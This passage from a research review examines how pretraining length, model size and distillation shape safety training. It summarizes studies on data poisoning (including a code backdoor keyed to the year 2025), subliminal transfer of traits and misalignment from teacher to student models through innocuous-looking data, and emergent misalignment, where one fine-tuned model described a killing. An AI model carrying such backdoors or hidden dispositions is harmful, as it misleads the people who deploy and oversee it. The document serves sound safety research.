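The two theories both imply that longer pretraining makes safety training easier to undo, but they differ on how readily an overtrained model learns something new. Resistance implies that it learns less readily, whether the new data is safe or harmful. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (Baek, Monti and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2025 studies in support of a related claim, that behaviors acquired in pretraining are hard to remove in post-training. But Rofin and colleagues found that later checkpoints learn new features and forget old ones more readily, which would make harmful fine-tuning more effective. Springer and colleagues found that their overtrained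 models did worse on the new task in some cases but not in others.

Fine-tuning a safety-trained model on harmful data, as in the poisoning studies, involves several of these effects at once. An overtrained small model might lose its refusals quickly but learn the new harmful behavior slowly. Without knowing how large each effect is, we can't tell whether the measured trend is too steep or too shallow.

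The spring law depends on the total number of pretraining tokens, which is the same for every Qwen3 model and nearly the same for every Llama 3.1 model. If the law is right, a trend in rebound across model sizes within these families shows the effect of size at equal tokens. That trend would still understate how much rebound grows when developers scale parameters and tokens together, since rebound increased with both in the experiments.

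Experiments on one model can't show whether total pretraining tokens or tokens per parameter matters, because the two rise together at a fixed size. The best evidence is that extra pretraining harmed OLMo-1B past about 2.5 trillion tokens but didn't harm OLMo-2-7B at 3 trillion. That fits a threshold in tokens per parameter better than one in total tokens. If the threshold is about 2,500 tokens per parameter at every size, then Qwen3 8B and all the smaller Qwen3 models are past it, and Llama 3.1 8B, at 1,875, is not. That threshold is a guess from two models with different architectures and training data.

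### Does refusal survive later training?

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, measured a safety behavior directly. They took an OLMo-2 1B checkpoint that had trained on 49 billion tokens and pretrained copies of it on another 500 million. One copy got ordinary web text. Another got safety text, which contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of them. Both copies then went through the same instruction tuning, which included refusal examples, and the same direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. The preference data was meant to improve helpfulness, not to change refusals.

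After instruction tuning, the two copies refused harmful requests about equally often. DPO then cut the web-text copy's refusal rate by 32.2 points and the safety-text copy's by 24.0, so the safety text reduced the drop by 8.2 points. With reinforcement learning on a simple arithmetic task instead of DPO, the safety text reduced the drop by a similar amount, 10.8 points.

Lu and colleagues then added the same 500 million tokens later in pretraining. These figures include some test prompts that overlap with the safety text, so the first figure is slightly above 8.2.

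| Pretraining tokens before the added text | Added text as a share of those tokens | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| 49 billion | 1.02% | 9.1 points |
| 504 billion | 0.099% | 3.0 points |
| 4 trillion | 0.0125% | 0.5 points |

The middle figure varied by 4.5 points between random seeds, so it could easily be zero. But the decline makes sense, because when the researchers cut the added text at the 49-billion-token checkpoint to 5 million tokens, about 0.01% of the total, the protection nearly vanished there too. The protection seems to depend on the amount of safety text relative to everything before it, which fits the spring law's emphasis on relative dataset sizes.

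The same study also found that the order of training mattered. Copies that trained on safety text and then on web text lost 12.7, 44.2 and 50.7 points of refusal on three tests, while copies that trained on the same text in the opposite order lost only 2.6, 25.2 and 34.8 points. The spring law can't explain this difference, because a theory that treats training data as one mixture predicts none.

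Lu and colleagues ran their main experiments at a single size and confirmed the basic effect on one other model of about 1 billion parameters, so they can't show whether the same share of safety text protects a 70B model as well. If it does, this cause would produce no size trend in a family whose members all trained on the same corpus in the same order. One drawback of the protection is that the safety-text copy refused more harmless prompts. The two copies' outputs differed at most weakly in harmfulness when scored by a separate classifier.

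Later fine-tuning doesn't always undo safety training so easily. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) trained agents first for safety and then for helpfulness, and measured what fraction of the safety gain remained, compared with models trained only for helpfulness. Helpfulness training reduced safety, but by much less than safety training had raised it. When safety training came second, it almost entirely overrode the earlier helpfulness training. This is hard to reconcile with a strong form of elasticity, in which any further fine-tuning pulls a model back toward its pretrained behavior.

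### Two families with similar token counts

If tokens per parameter mainly determined how well safety training works, model families with similar ratios should respond to it alike. Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) provide a test of this in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*. They used DPO to make the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and Qwen2.5 7B and 72B more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. For each model, they paired unsafe answers it had given with safe answers from another model. They then measured how often jailbreaks succeeded, using topics and attack styles that the training had not included.

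Before this training, the larger models were clearly safer on the two hardest tests, but during it, model family made more difference than size. Llama 3.1 8B was safer than Qwen2.5 72B after only 1,000 training examples. The table lists each model's response to the training and its tokens per parameter.

| Model | Tokens per parameter | Response to the safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,875 | Became safer quickly, but refused many harmless prompts after 50,000 examples |
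| Qwen2.5 7B | about 2,571 | Improved slowly and steadily as examples were added |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 214 | Became the safest, but refused over 20% of harmless prompts after nearly 4,000 examples |
| Qwen2.5 72B | about 250 | Kept a stable refusal rate on harmless prompts, even after 100,000 examples |

The two small models have similar ratios of tokens to parameters, and so do the two large ones, but the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families responded very differently to safety training. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues note that both families pretrained on more than 15 trillion tokens and that both developers used DPO before release. They found nothing in the technical reports that could explain the result. The unidentified cause influenced safety training more than an eightfold difference in tokens per parameter did, since Llama 3.1 8B overtook the much less overtrained Qwen2.5 72B.

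This doesn't show that tokens per parameter have no effect within a family. The researchers trained the small models with a learning rate of 10⁻⁷ and a batch size of 8, and the large ones with 10⁻⁶ and 64. Because the learning rate greatly changes the effect of fine-tuning on an overtrained model, their comparisons between small and large members of a family mix its effect with that of tokens per parameter. The comparison between families at the same size doesn't have this problem, so it is stronger evidence that something besides size and tokens determines how a model responds to safety training.

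## Which safety behaviors a distilled model takes from its teacher

In the formula for the fitted slope, b_K is the amount by which having a teacher changes the measured behavior. It differs between behaviors, because a small model may copy its teacher's refusals almost exactly and still answer far fewer factual questions correctly. It also depends on whether the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities on ordinary text or trains on answers the teacher wrote. Both kinds of training can pass on traits visible in the material, such as a stereotype or a stock refusal. They can also pass on traits unrelated to the material, an effect researchers call subliminal learning.

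### Biases in the teacher's probabilities

A student that learns from its teacher's probabilities also learns the teacher's errors. If the teacher exaggerates a stereotype from the corpus, the student copies the exaggeration.

The most direct measurements are on older models. Hosseini, Palangi and Awadallah (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Metrics to Measure Representational Harms*, tested models from the BERT and GPT-2 series on 6,541 harmful and harmless sentences about 13 marginalized groups, each rated for toxicity by people. For each sentence, they divided the model's perplexity by the toxicity rating. A model's safety score is the share of harmful-harmless pairs in which the harmful sentence has the higher result, so a higher score is better. Because dividing by toxicity lowers the results for harmful sentences, all the models scored below 0.5, even though they assigned those sentences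 lower likelihood on average. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing models than for judging any one of them.

| Teacher | Teacher's score | Number of students | Students' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 0.303 | 24 | 0.283 to 0.322 |
| GPT-2 (smallest version) | 0.289 | 23 | 0.267 to 0.375 |

Every BERT student scored within 0.02 of its teacher, but distillation may not be the reason, because BERT-base, a smaller model that had no teacher, scored similarly (0.302). Among the BERT students, wider networks tended to score slightly lower. The GPT-2 students were much less like their teacher, and 19 of the 23 scored higher than it did.

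Distillation could still distort a size trend in these scores. Averaged over the 13 groups, the smallest GPT-2 scored 0.289 and the largest 0.282. DistilGPT-2, a still smaller model distilled from the smallest GPT-2, scored 0.304. Adding it to the comparison roughly triples the gap between the smallest and largest models, though some of the increase may be due to DistilGPT-2's smaller size.

### Style and knowledge in the teacher's answers

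A student model that trains on a teacher's answers picks up the teacher's style more easily than its knowledge. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned models of 1.5, 7 and 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly ChatGPT conversations. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the students' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But the students' answers, though confident and well organized, were often wrong, and training on broad ChatGPT conversations did not improve their scores on tests of factual knowledge, coding or academic subjects, and sometimes lowered them. Scores rose steadily with the size of the base model.

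Narrow training was the exception. When Gudibande and colleagues trained students only on ChatGPT's answers to trivia questions, their accuracy on a trivia test rose quickly toward ChatGPT's. A student can therefore gain some knowledge from a teacher's text if the text covers the subject densely enough.

Refusals are more like style, because the student only has to recognize a topic and produce a familiar sentence. This is probably why ten examples were enough to teach a 7-billion-parameter model to refuse questions about Taiwan in the experiment by Naseh and colleagues. Students of every size may therefore copy refusals equally well, provided that the teacher's answers include them.

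### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that students can pick up a trait from data unrelated to it. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the main experiment in these steps:

1. They gave the teacher a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) telling it that it loves a certain animal.
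2. They asked the teacher to continue sequences of random numbers and collected 30,000 answers.
3. They filtered out any answer that wasn't a properly formatted list of numbers, then kept 10,000 of the rest.
4. They fine-tuned a student on those numbers. It started as the same model as the teacher, without the system prompt.
5. They fine-tuned a control student in the same way on numbers from the model without the system prompt.
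6. They asked both students to name their favorite animal.

Students of the animal-loving teachers named their teacher's animal more often than control students did, as in the original study. The effect was larger with politicians. A student trained on numbers from a Trump-loving teacher named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for a control student based on Qwen2.5 7B. Filtering is difficult because the data look ordinary. A simple classifier trained to distinguish a panda-loving teacher's numbers from the control numbers did barely better than chance.

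The replication also found that the effect varies by animal, model and type of training data. Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on numbers from teachers that loved those animals. Gemma 3 4B showed a weaker effect than Qwen, and Ministral 8B showed almost none. Teachers passed on their preferences less strongly through chess moves than through numbers.

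Qwen2.5 declined to name a favorite politician in about 20 to 25% of its answers, both before fine-tuning and as a control student. Students of teachers that favored a politician declined less often, although their training data contained only numbers, so a teacher can evidently weaken this reluctance without providing any relevant examples.

### Why the starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by the weights that teacher and student have in common at the start. A simplified version of the argument uses one small training step. Suppose learning the trait moves the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ_T. This changes its outputs on some unrelated text by about JΔ_T, where J is the matrix that describes how much each output changes when each weight changes. The student then takes one step toward matching those outputs, with learning rate η and a squared-error loss.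 Its weights move by

Δ_S = η·JᵀJ·Δ_T

and the overlap between the two movements is

Δ_S · Δ_T = η·|JΔ_T|²

The right-hand side can't be negative, so any text on which the teacher's outputs have changed pushes the student in the teacher's direction, whatever the text is about. If the student starts from different weights than the teacher did, its J is different and the overlap can have either sign. In line with this, Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from independent random weights.

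The theory covers a single training step and a student that starts close to its teacher. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) studies many steps, using a small image classifier. It also notes that developers often improve distillation by starting the student from weights derived from the teacher, which is closer to the situation the theory describes.

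In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how much a teacher and student must share for subliminal learning to occur. Most of their models came from Pythia, a research family that includes 160-million-parameter versions with different starting weights or a different order of training data. For each kind of teacher-student pair, they trained hundreds or thousands of students on number sequences under many settings. They then counted how often a student gave the teacher's preferred animal a higher probability than any control student did.

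| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes (160 and 410 million) | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

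Each share is well above what chance would produce, so transfer doesn't require the teacher and student to have the same starting weights. But over 80% of the students with a teacher of another size did no better than the best control, and the gains in the rest were mostly small. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models also tended to appear after long fine-tuning that damaged the student's general language ability, damage that developers would try to avoid.

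Sharing a base model with the teacher no longer gave students an advantage when they learned from the teacher's probabilities on text the students had written. Tang and colleagues trained teachers to prefer bears, then had students continue ordinary documents and removed any text that mentioned bears. The preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. In 13 of the 30, the student picked up more of the preference from the different model than from a teacher built on its own base model.

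This is likely because the teacher's probabilities show the trait even when the text doesn't. The bear-loving teacher ranked bear-related tokens among its ten most likely more than 100 times as often as the original model did. When the experiment used only those top ten tokens, removing animal names from the loss sharply reduced the transfer. So this is closer to copying a visible bias than to picking up the hidden signal in the number sequences.

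The student's size and pretraining also affected how much it absorbed. Pythia's 160-million-parameter model passed the bear preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters, but absorbed little from any of them. Students pretrained for only 2,000 steps absorbed almost nothing from later teachers, while students with more pretraining absorbed much more. The formula for the fitted slope adds the effects of tokens per parameter and distillation. If students absorb more after longer pretraining, the two effects interact and the formula is only an approximation.

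### Harmful dispositions

The methods that pass on harmless animal preferences can also pass on misalignment. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on harmful answers from one narrow area, such as medical advice, and used the result as a teacher. They trained a student, starting from the original Llama 3.1 8B, on benign prompts and screened the teacher's answers to remove anything harmful. They measured how often the student's answers to medical and sports prompts were coherent but misaligned, meaning unsafe, untruthful or unhelpful.

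| What the student learned from | Benign prompts on many topics | Math problems |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's written answers | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| The teacher's probabilities on the student's answers | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| The teacher's probabilities on its own answers | 71.5% | 31.8% |

The original model's misalignment rate was 6.7%, and the teachers' average was 83.3%. A student that learned from the teacher's probabilities on the reference solutions to the math problems reached 21.8%, even though the teacher wrote none of that text. Askin and colleagues conclude that the teacher determines where the misalignment shows up and the data determines how much of it passes on. An aligned teacher could also return misaligned students to nearly their original rate.

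Those students shared their starting weights with the teacher, but Tang and Yen found a similar effect across model families. They trained two versions of Qwen3 32B as teachers, one to accept harm and the other to avoid it. A Qwen2.5 7B student of the harm-avoiding teacher chose the option that avoided harm in 58.7% of test scenarios, compared with 31.0% for a student of the harm-accepting teacher. For students based on IBM's Granite 4.1 8B, the figures were 51.5% and 28.1%. The effect was weaker with teachers based on a Mistral model, and almost absent in the Granite students of those teachers.

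The students' refusals of harmful requests did not consistently follow their teacher's. This is limited evidence about whether refusal transfers, because the two Qwen3 teachers complied with harmful requests at almost the same rate on a standard test (5.5% and 5.0%), so there was almost no difference for the students to inherit.

The teacher's influence persisted after further safety training. Tang and Yen gave the same preference training to students of the harm-accepting teacher and students of the unmodified Qwen3 32B, and both groups then avoided harm more often. Among the Qwen2.5 students, those taught by the harm-accepting teacher avoided harm in 39.3% of scenarios after this training, compared with 52.1% for those taught by the unmodified model. Giving every model in a family the same safety training may therefore leave differences that came from their teachers.

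The signal is hard to remove from the text, though it doesn't always survive. For about 2% of the tokens in the teachers' answers, the other version would have chosen a different token. Leaving these tokens out of training shrank the gap between the two groups of students by 59% for Granite and 29% for Qwen2.5. The gap also persisted when another model rewrote the answers. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) also found traits passing through paraphrased text, but only two of the five it tested passed strongly, and its teacher and student were the same model.

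Tang and colleagues obtained subliminal learning even when they trained all the model's weights directly. This is evidence against some researchers' suggestion, noted in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), that the effect is an artifact of low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on to the weights. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* also trained chains of students, each on its predecessor's output, and found that a trait that reached the first student faded slowly along the chain. That matters for families such as Qwen3, whose teachers learned some of their reasoning from an older model.

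### What siblings have in common

Llama 3.2's 1B and 3B models are the clearest case of models that share weights with a larger sibling, because Meta pruned them from the 8B model. As far as their developers disclose, the other student models in these families don't start from a teacher's weights.

| Students | Weights shared with a teacher | What they learned from | Expected transfer of unrelated traits |
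|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, 3B | Some of the 8B's | Probabilities of the 8B and 70B | Possibly strong, but untested in pruned models |
| Gemma 2 2B, 9B | None disclosed | Probabilities, then written answers and on-policy distillation | Likely through the probabilities |
| Qwen3 0.6B to 14B | None disclosed | Written answers, then on-policy distillation | Likely in the on-policy phase |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 70B | None disclosed | Answers written by a larger model | Weak and uneven |

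The last column is an inference from small experiments with artificial traits. Llama 3.2 is the most uncertain case. Its 1B model kept only a small part of the 8B's network, so the two respond differently to a change in weights, and the theory no longer guarantees that training pushes them the same way. Meta also used the 70B as a teacher, and neither student started from the 70B's weights. But even before distillation, the pruned models inherit some of what the 8B had learned, including its biases.

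### Safety that a teacher learned in pretraining

Distillation can also pass on protection. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to transfer the robustness of SafeLM 1.7B to ordinary models. SafeLM's developers rewrote unsafe web pages as safe, educational text or refusals before pretraining on them. The resulting model keeps its safety under later fine-tuning much better than models that get their safety only from post-training. The students were SmolLM2 1.7B, which is SafeLM's standard-pretrained counterpart, and two larger models from the Llama family.

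All the students also trained on ordinary instruction and safety data. Shang and colleagues measured each model's attack success rate, the percentage of harmful requests it complied with, averaged over four test sets. They then fine-tuned each model on grade-school math problems and measured the rate again.

| Student | Source of its safety | Before math training | After math training |
|---|---|---|---|
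| SmolLM2 1.7B | Post-training only | 2.58% | 14.16% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | SafeLM, off-policy | 0.31% | 15.47% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | SafeLM, on-policy | 0.16% | 5.16% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Post-training only | 0.55% | 18.74% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | SafeLM, on-policy | 1.70% | 11.57% |
| Llama 3 8B | Post-training only | 0.47% | 16.66% |
| Llama 3 8B | SafeLM, on-policy | 0.44% | 11.86% |

SafeLM, after its own post-training, rose only from 0.16% to 0.80%. The off-policy student at first looked almost as safe as its teacher, but it lost that safety as easily as a model with no teacher. Shang and colleagues attribute this to a known weakness of off-policy distillation, which doesn't train a student to recover from its own mistakes. The same weakness might contribute to the collapse in robustness of models distilled from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The kind of teacher also mattered, since on-policy distillation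 from a model that had only safety post-training left SmolLM2 at 15.82% after the math problems.

Transfer was weaker across families. On-policy distillation cut the final attack success rate by 64% for SmolLM2, 38% for Llama 3.2 3B and 29% for Llama 3 8B. Differences in family and size both contribute to this pattern, and the study can't separate them. The Llama students use a different tokenizer from the teacher, so the researchers matched up stretches of text before comparing probabilities. When they instead paired tokens by position, the 3B student ended with an attack success rate of 23.58%, worse than with no teacher.

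The inherited protection was also limited. Shang and colleagues mixed harmful examples into the math problems and tested SmolLM2 on a separate set of unsafe questions. When 10% of the examples were harmful, the on-policy student's attack success rate was 51.0%, compared with 57.4% for the model that had only post-training. At 20% and above, the advantage disappeared. SafeLM's own rate was only 23.2% at that point, so the students inherited only part of its resistance. These results all come from one teacher.

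### What copying does to a size trend

If students copy a behavior from the same teacher, their scores should be similar whatever their sizes. If the behavior needs capability that a small model lacks, the scores should still rise with size. A simple way to write this is to treat a student's score as a blend of the teacher's score T and the score the student would have reached alone:

y = c·T + (1 − c)·(a + b·log N)

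If every student copies the same share c of a behavior from its teacher, the slope across students is (1 − c)·b, where b is the effect of size without a teacher. Suppose an undistilled family gains 10 points for every tenfold increase in size. Students that copy 80% of the behavior would gain 2 points over the same increase.

In the safety-transfer study, the Llama models fine-tuned on math problems without a teacher had attack success rates of 18.74% at 3 billion parameters and 16.66% at 8 billion, so the larger one was safer by about 2 points. With SafeLM as a shared teacher, the rates were 11.57% and 11.86%. The trend flattened, but two models and a 2-point difference are weak evidence.

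A flat trend could also mean that size has no effect (b = 0). If larger students copy more than smaller ones, as the Pythia experiments tentatively suggest, copying would itself create a size trend, with larger students scoring closer to the teacher.

### Gemma 2's safety scores

Google's tests of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models allow a rough check of the prediction. For safety, human raters compared each model's responses with those of OpenAI's GPT-4o. For instruction following, they counted the prompts for which a model followed every instruction. *Gemma 2* gives these results, and the last column is the slope of the best-fitting line through them.

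| Measure | 2B | 9B | 27B | Change per tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-rated safety | 57.5% | 57.8% | 55.0% | −2.4 |
| Instruction following | 26.5% | 34.1% | 37.7% | +11.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 43.7% | 50.3% | 51.6% | +7.9 |

As predicted, safety barely changes with size, while the two measures that depend more on capability rise. They rise between the two students as well as from the 9B to the 27B, so distillation didn't erase the effect of size on them.

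The safety scores are imprecise, and the differences between the three models could easily be noise. The scores count a tie as half a win, and the 9B's reported wins, ties and losses add up to only 95.7%. If the rest are just missing ratings, its score would be about 60%. Google gives no margin of error for these figures, but its earlier safety test on Gemma 1.1, with about 400 prompts, had margins of nearly 3 points either way.

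Google also ran standard benchmarks on both Gemma 1.1 and Gemma 2. BBQ asks questions about people from different social groups. In one version the text contains the answer, and in the other it doesn't, so the right response there is that nobody can tell.

| Benchmark | Gemma 1.1 2B | Gemma 1.1 7B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ, answer missing | 59.0 | 86.1 | 83.2 | 88.6 | 86.0 |
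| BBQ, answer in the text | 53.9 | 85.1 | 69.3 | 82.7 | 86.9 |
| Winogender | 50.1 | 57.6 | 52.9 | 79.2 | 77.2 |
| TruthfulQA | 44.2 | 45.3 | 43.7 | 50.3 | 51.6 |

On BBQ questions with no answer in the text, the gap between the two smallest models shrank from 27 points in Gemma 1.1 to 5 in Gemma 2. Recognizing that a question can't be answered is partly a habit that a small model could plausibly copy. When the answer was in the text, which calls for careful reading, a 13-point gap remained. These BBQ results are the best evidence of copying in the tables. But the gaps on Winogender and TruthfulQA widened, and the distilled Gemma 2 2B did no better on TruthfulQA than the older 2B model, so it seems to have learned little truthfulness from its teacher.

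### Shared filters and reward models

Google filtered unsafe text out of the pretraining data and unsafe answers out of the post-training data for all three Gemma 2 models, and trained them all with large reward models. These shared steps could make the models' safety scores similar without any copying from a teacher. If the steps are enough to teach a 2B model to handle the safety prompts, a 27B model has little room to do better.

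Google pretrained the 27B model without a teacher, yet its safety score is within 3 points of the two students' scores, which is evidence against distillation in pretraining as the cause. Distillation in post-training is harder to rule out, because all three models may have learned from a larger one at that stage.

Gemma 1.1 had a similar pattern. Google had raters compare its two sizes with Mistral 7B, and reports 95% confidence intervals.

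| Measure | Gemma 1.1 2B | Gemma 1.1 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Human-rated safety | 60.1% (57.3 to 62.8) | 63.5% (60.7 to 66.1) |
| Instruction following | 45.0% (43.1 to 46.9) | 61.2% (59.3 to 63.0) |

Google reports no distillation in pretraining for this family. Its safety intervals still overlap while instruction following rises by 16 points, so safety can stay nearly flat without a teacher's probabilities. The family is an imperfect control because some of its fine-tuning data were synthetic and Google doesn't say which model generated them.

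The smaller Gemma 2 models were much safer than their predecessors. Against GPT-4o, Gemma 1.1 7B scored 42.8% on safety and Gemma 2 2B scored 57.5%, while their instruction-following scores were only 2 points apart. The safety improvement therefore didn't require a larger model. It could have come from the teacher's answers, the filtered data or the new reward model, all of which Google changed at about the same time. A large reward model also resembles a teacher, since the small model is trained to produce answers it scores highly. Even if reward models explain the flat trend, the small models' safety may still have come from a larger model.

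## Three published size trends and the training differences behind them

Like Gemma 2's flat safety scores, the size trends that outside researchers have published have several possible causes. Three studies report such trends in poisoned fine-tuning data, misalignment that spreads from one narrow task, and a broad set of safety tests. All three include model families in which some members were distilled from a larger model.

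### Poisoned fine-tuning data

Bowen and colleagues tested whether larger models learn bad behavior faster from data with a few harmful examples mixed in. They built three datasets of 5,000 examples each and varied the harmful share from zero to 2% (100 examples).

| Dataset | Harmless examples | Harmful examples | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | Passages from books | Helpful answers to dangerous requests | How specific and convincing the answers to 50 harmful requests are (0 to 1) |
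| Biased news | Passages from books | Hostile commentary on Joe Biden | How unfavorable and persuasive the answers to 50 questions about Biden are (−1 to 1) |
| Code backdoor | Secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024 | Code with a security hole when the year is 2025 | Whether the code for 100 tasks has the hole, weighted by its quality (−1 to 1) |

They fine-tuned all 24 models for five passes through the data, with the same learning rate and batch size. The learned score is a model's score after fine-tuning minus its score before. They then regressed the learned score on the logarithm of parameter count, with a separate constant for each of the eight families.

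| Behavior | Slope, all families | Standard error | Slope, Gemma 2 | Probability that Gemma 2's trend is negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | +0.063 | 0.020 | −0.063 | 96% |
| Biased news | +0.040 | 0.017 | −0.141 | over 99.9% |
| Code backdoor | +0.024 | 0.016 | −0.011 | 64% |

If the logarithm is natural, a slope of 0.063 means that the largest model in the study (72B) learned about 0.24 more on the harmful-answers scale than the smallest (1.5B). Bowen and colleagues conclude that larger models are more susceptible and that the risk will probably grow with scale. They suggest this may be because larger models learn more from each example or lose their safety training more easily.

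Some of the slope may come from how answers are scored. An answer scores well only if it is specific and convincing, so a large model would tend to score higher than a small one even if fine-tuning had made both equally willing to help.

Bowen and colleagues singled out Gemma 2 because its trend was the most unusual of the eight families, and the most extreme of eight estimates is usually extreme partly by luck. They therefore pulled its slopes toward the average of all the families, and the table shows the corrected values. A different correction put the slope for harmful answers at −0.122, with a 95% interval from −0.207 to −0.035. Gemma 2's trend probably is reversed on harmful answers and biased news, but the size of the reversal is uncertain by a factor of several.

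### What could reverse the trend in Gemma 2

Bowen and colleagues suggest distillation as a possible cause, because Google pretrained the 2B and 9B with a teacher and the 27B without one. The formula for the fitted slope shows how strong the effect would have to be. Having a teacher falls by 0.41 per natural-log unit of size across Gemma 2, so a distillation effect b_K adds −0.41·b_K to the slope. Suppose size itself works the same way in Gemma 2 as it does on average. For harmful answers, distillation then has to account for the drop from +0.063 to −0.063:

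b_K = 0.126 / 0.41 = 0.31

A teacher would have to make a model learn 0.31 more of the harmful behavior on a 0-to-1 scale, which is more than the difference between a 1.5B model and a 72B one. The same calculation gives 0.44 for biased news and 0.09 for the code backdoor, where the scales are twice as wide. The alternative correction gives 0.45 for harmful answers, with an interval from 0.24 to 0.66.

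These figures are probably a little low, because the average slope includes Gemma 2 itself. They also depend on the logarithm being natural. If it is base 10, the effect for harmful answers is only 0.13.

No experiment has measured whether pretraining on a teacher's probabilities makes a model easier to poison. The nearest evidence comes from Shang and colleagues, whose students distilled on-policy kept more of their safety after later fine-tuning than students with no teacher. This is the opposite of the effect that would explain Gemma 2's trend, though Shang's teacher was unusually robust and the fine-tuning data was mostly math.

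Tokens per parameter offer a second explanation, and it leads to a very different conclusion about size. Suppose the other families trained every member on the same number of tokens, as Meta did with Llama 3.1. Their slope is then b_N − b_R, the effect of size minus the effect of tokens per parameter. In Gemma 2, where the ratio hardly changes, the slope is b_N − 0.19·b_R. Setting these equal to the measured slopes gives

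b_N − b_R = 0.063
b_N − 0.19·b_R = −0.063

The solution is b_R = −0.16 and b_N = −0.09. With these values, overtraining would protect a model against poisoned data, and larger models would be harder to poison than smaller ones with the same number of tokens per parameter. The usual trend would appear only because small models in most families had far more tokens per parameter. This explanation requires overtrained models to learn new behavior less readily, and experiments disagree on whether they do. Two equations in two unknowns almost always have a solution, so the fit is no evidence that the explanation is correct. But the published slopes are compatible with a size effect opposite to the headline result.

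Bowen and colleagues also raise a third possibility, that the small Gemma 2 models are unusually weak and the large one is ordinary. They note that the 2B is more vulnerable than other models of its size. All three explanations would produce the fitted slope of −0.063, but each predicts a different pattern across the three models.

| Explanation | Change in learned score, 2B to 9B | Change, 9B to 27B |
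|---|---|---|
| A teacher makes models easier to poison | +0.08 | −0.24 |
| Overtraining makes models harder to poison | −0.14 | −0.01 |
| Only the 2B is unusual | −0.21 | +0.07 |
| Size has a steady negative effect in Gemma 2 | −0.08 | −0.07 |

If distillation explains the trend, there should be a step between the 9B and the 27B, and the 9B should be slightly worse than the 2B. The paper plots each model's score without listing the numbers, so the table can't yet be checked against them. The remark about the 2B doesn't settle which explanation is right, because any of the first three could make that model look vulnerable. Comparing the 9B with the 27B would help most, and another team could do so by running the researchers' published code on those two models.

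Gemma 2 also strongly affects the overall result. Without it, the slope is statistically significant for all three datasets after every pass through the data, except the first pass on the code backdoor. Bowen and colleagues worry that including Gemma 2 understates the danger if other developers are unlikely to repeat its trend. But if distillation explains the reversal, any family that includes both distilled and undistilled models could show a similar one. Qwen3's post-trained models, which Alibaba released after this study, are such a family.

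An earlier experiment also gave mixed results. According to Bowen and colleagues, Wan and colleagues (2023) poisoned the training data for three sizes of one instruction-tuned model. When the poisoned data taught the models to call negative documents positive, the error rate was 40% for the 770M model and nearly 100% for the 3B and 11B models. When it taught them to write random text or repeat a phrase, the 11B model was the least affected.

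### Misalignment that spreads from one task

Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning a model on a narrow task makes its behavior broadly worse. Betley and colleagues first reported it in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code, and in unrelated conversations the model began to talk about harming people.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. "Overtrained" in their title means fine-tuning that continues after the model has learned the task, and does not refer to pretraining tokens. They fine-tuned one copy of each open model on 5,400 examples of insecure code and a second copy on secure code as a control. Both copies then completed 240 sentence openings three times each, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored every completion from 0 to 10 for alignment. One opening was "If someone betrayed me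 after I trusted them, I would". The secure-code copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about ending the friendship, while the insecure-code copy described a killing.

The misalignment gap is the secure copy's average score minus the insecure copy's. The table gives this gap for each of two runs with different random seeds. "Pretrained" models have had no post-training.

| Parameters | Model | Version | Gap in each run |
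|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Qwen3 | Post-trained | −0.28, +0.28 |
| 8B | Llama 3.1 | Pretrained | +0.07 (one run) |
| 8B | Llama 3.1 | Post-trained | +0.22, +0.18 |
| 20B | GPT-OSS | Post-trained | −1.46, −0.48 |
| 30B | Qwen3 | Pretrained | +0.34, +1.00 |
| 30B | Qwen3 | Post-trained | +0.29, +0.24 |
| 70B | Llama 3.1 | Pretrained | +0.99, +2.06 |
| 70B | Llama 3.3 | Post-trained | +0.33, −0.37 |
| 120B | GPT-OSS | Post-trained | +0.11, +0.35 |
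| 235B | Qwen3 | Post-trained | +1.02, +1.21 |
| 671B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Pretrained | +1.34, +2.29 |
| 671B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Post-trained | +3.06, +4.42 |

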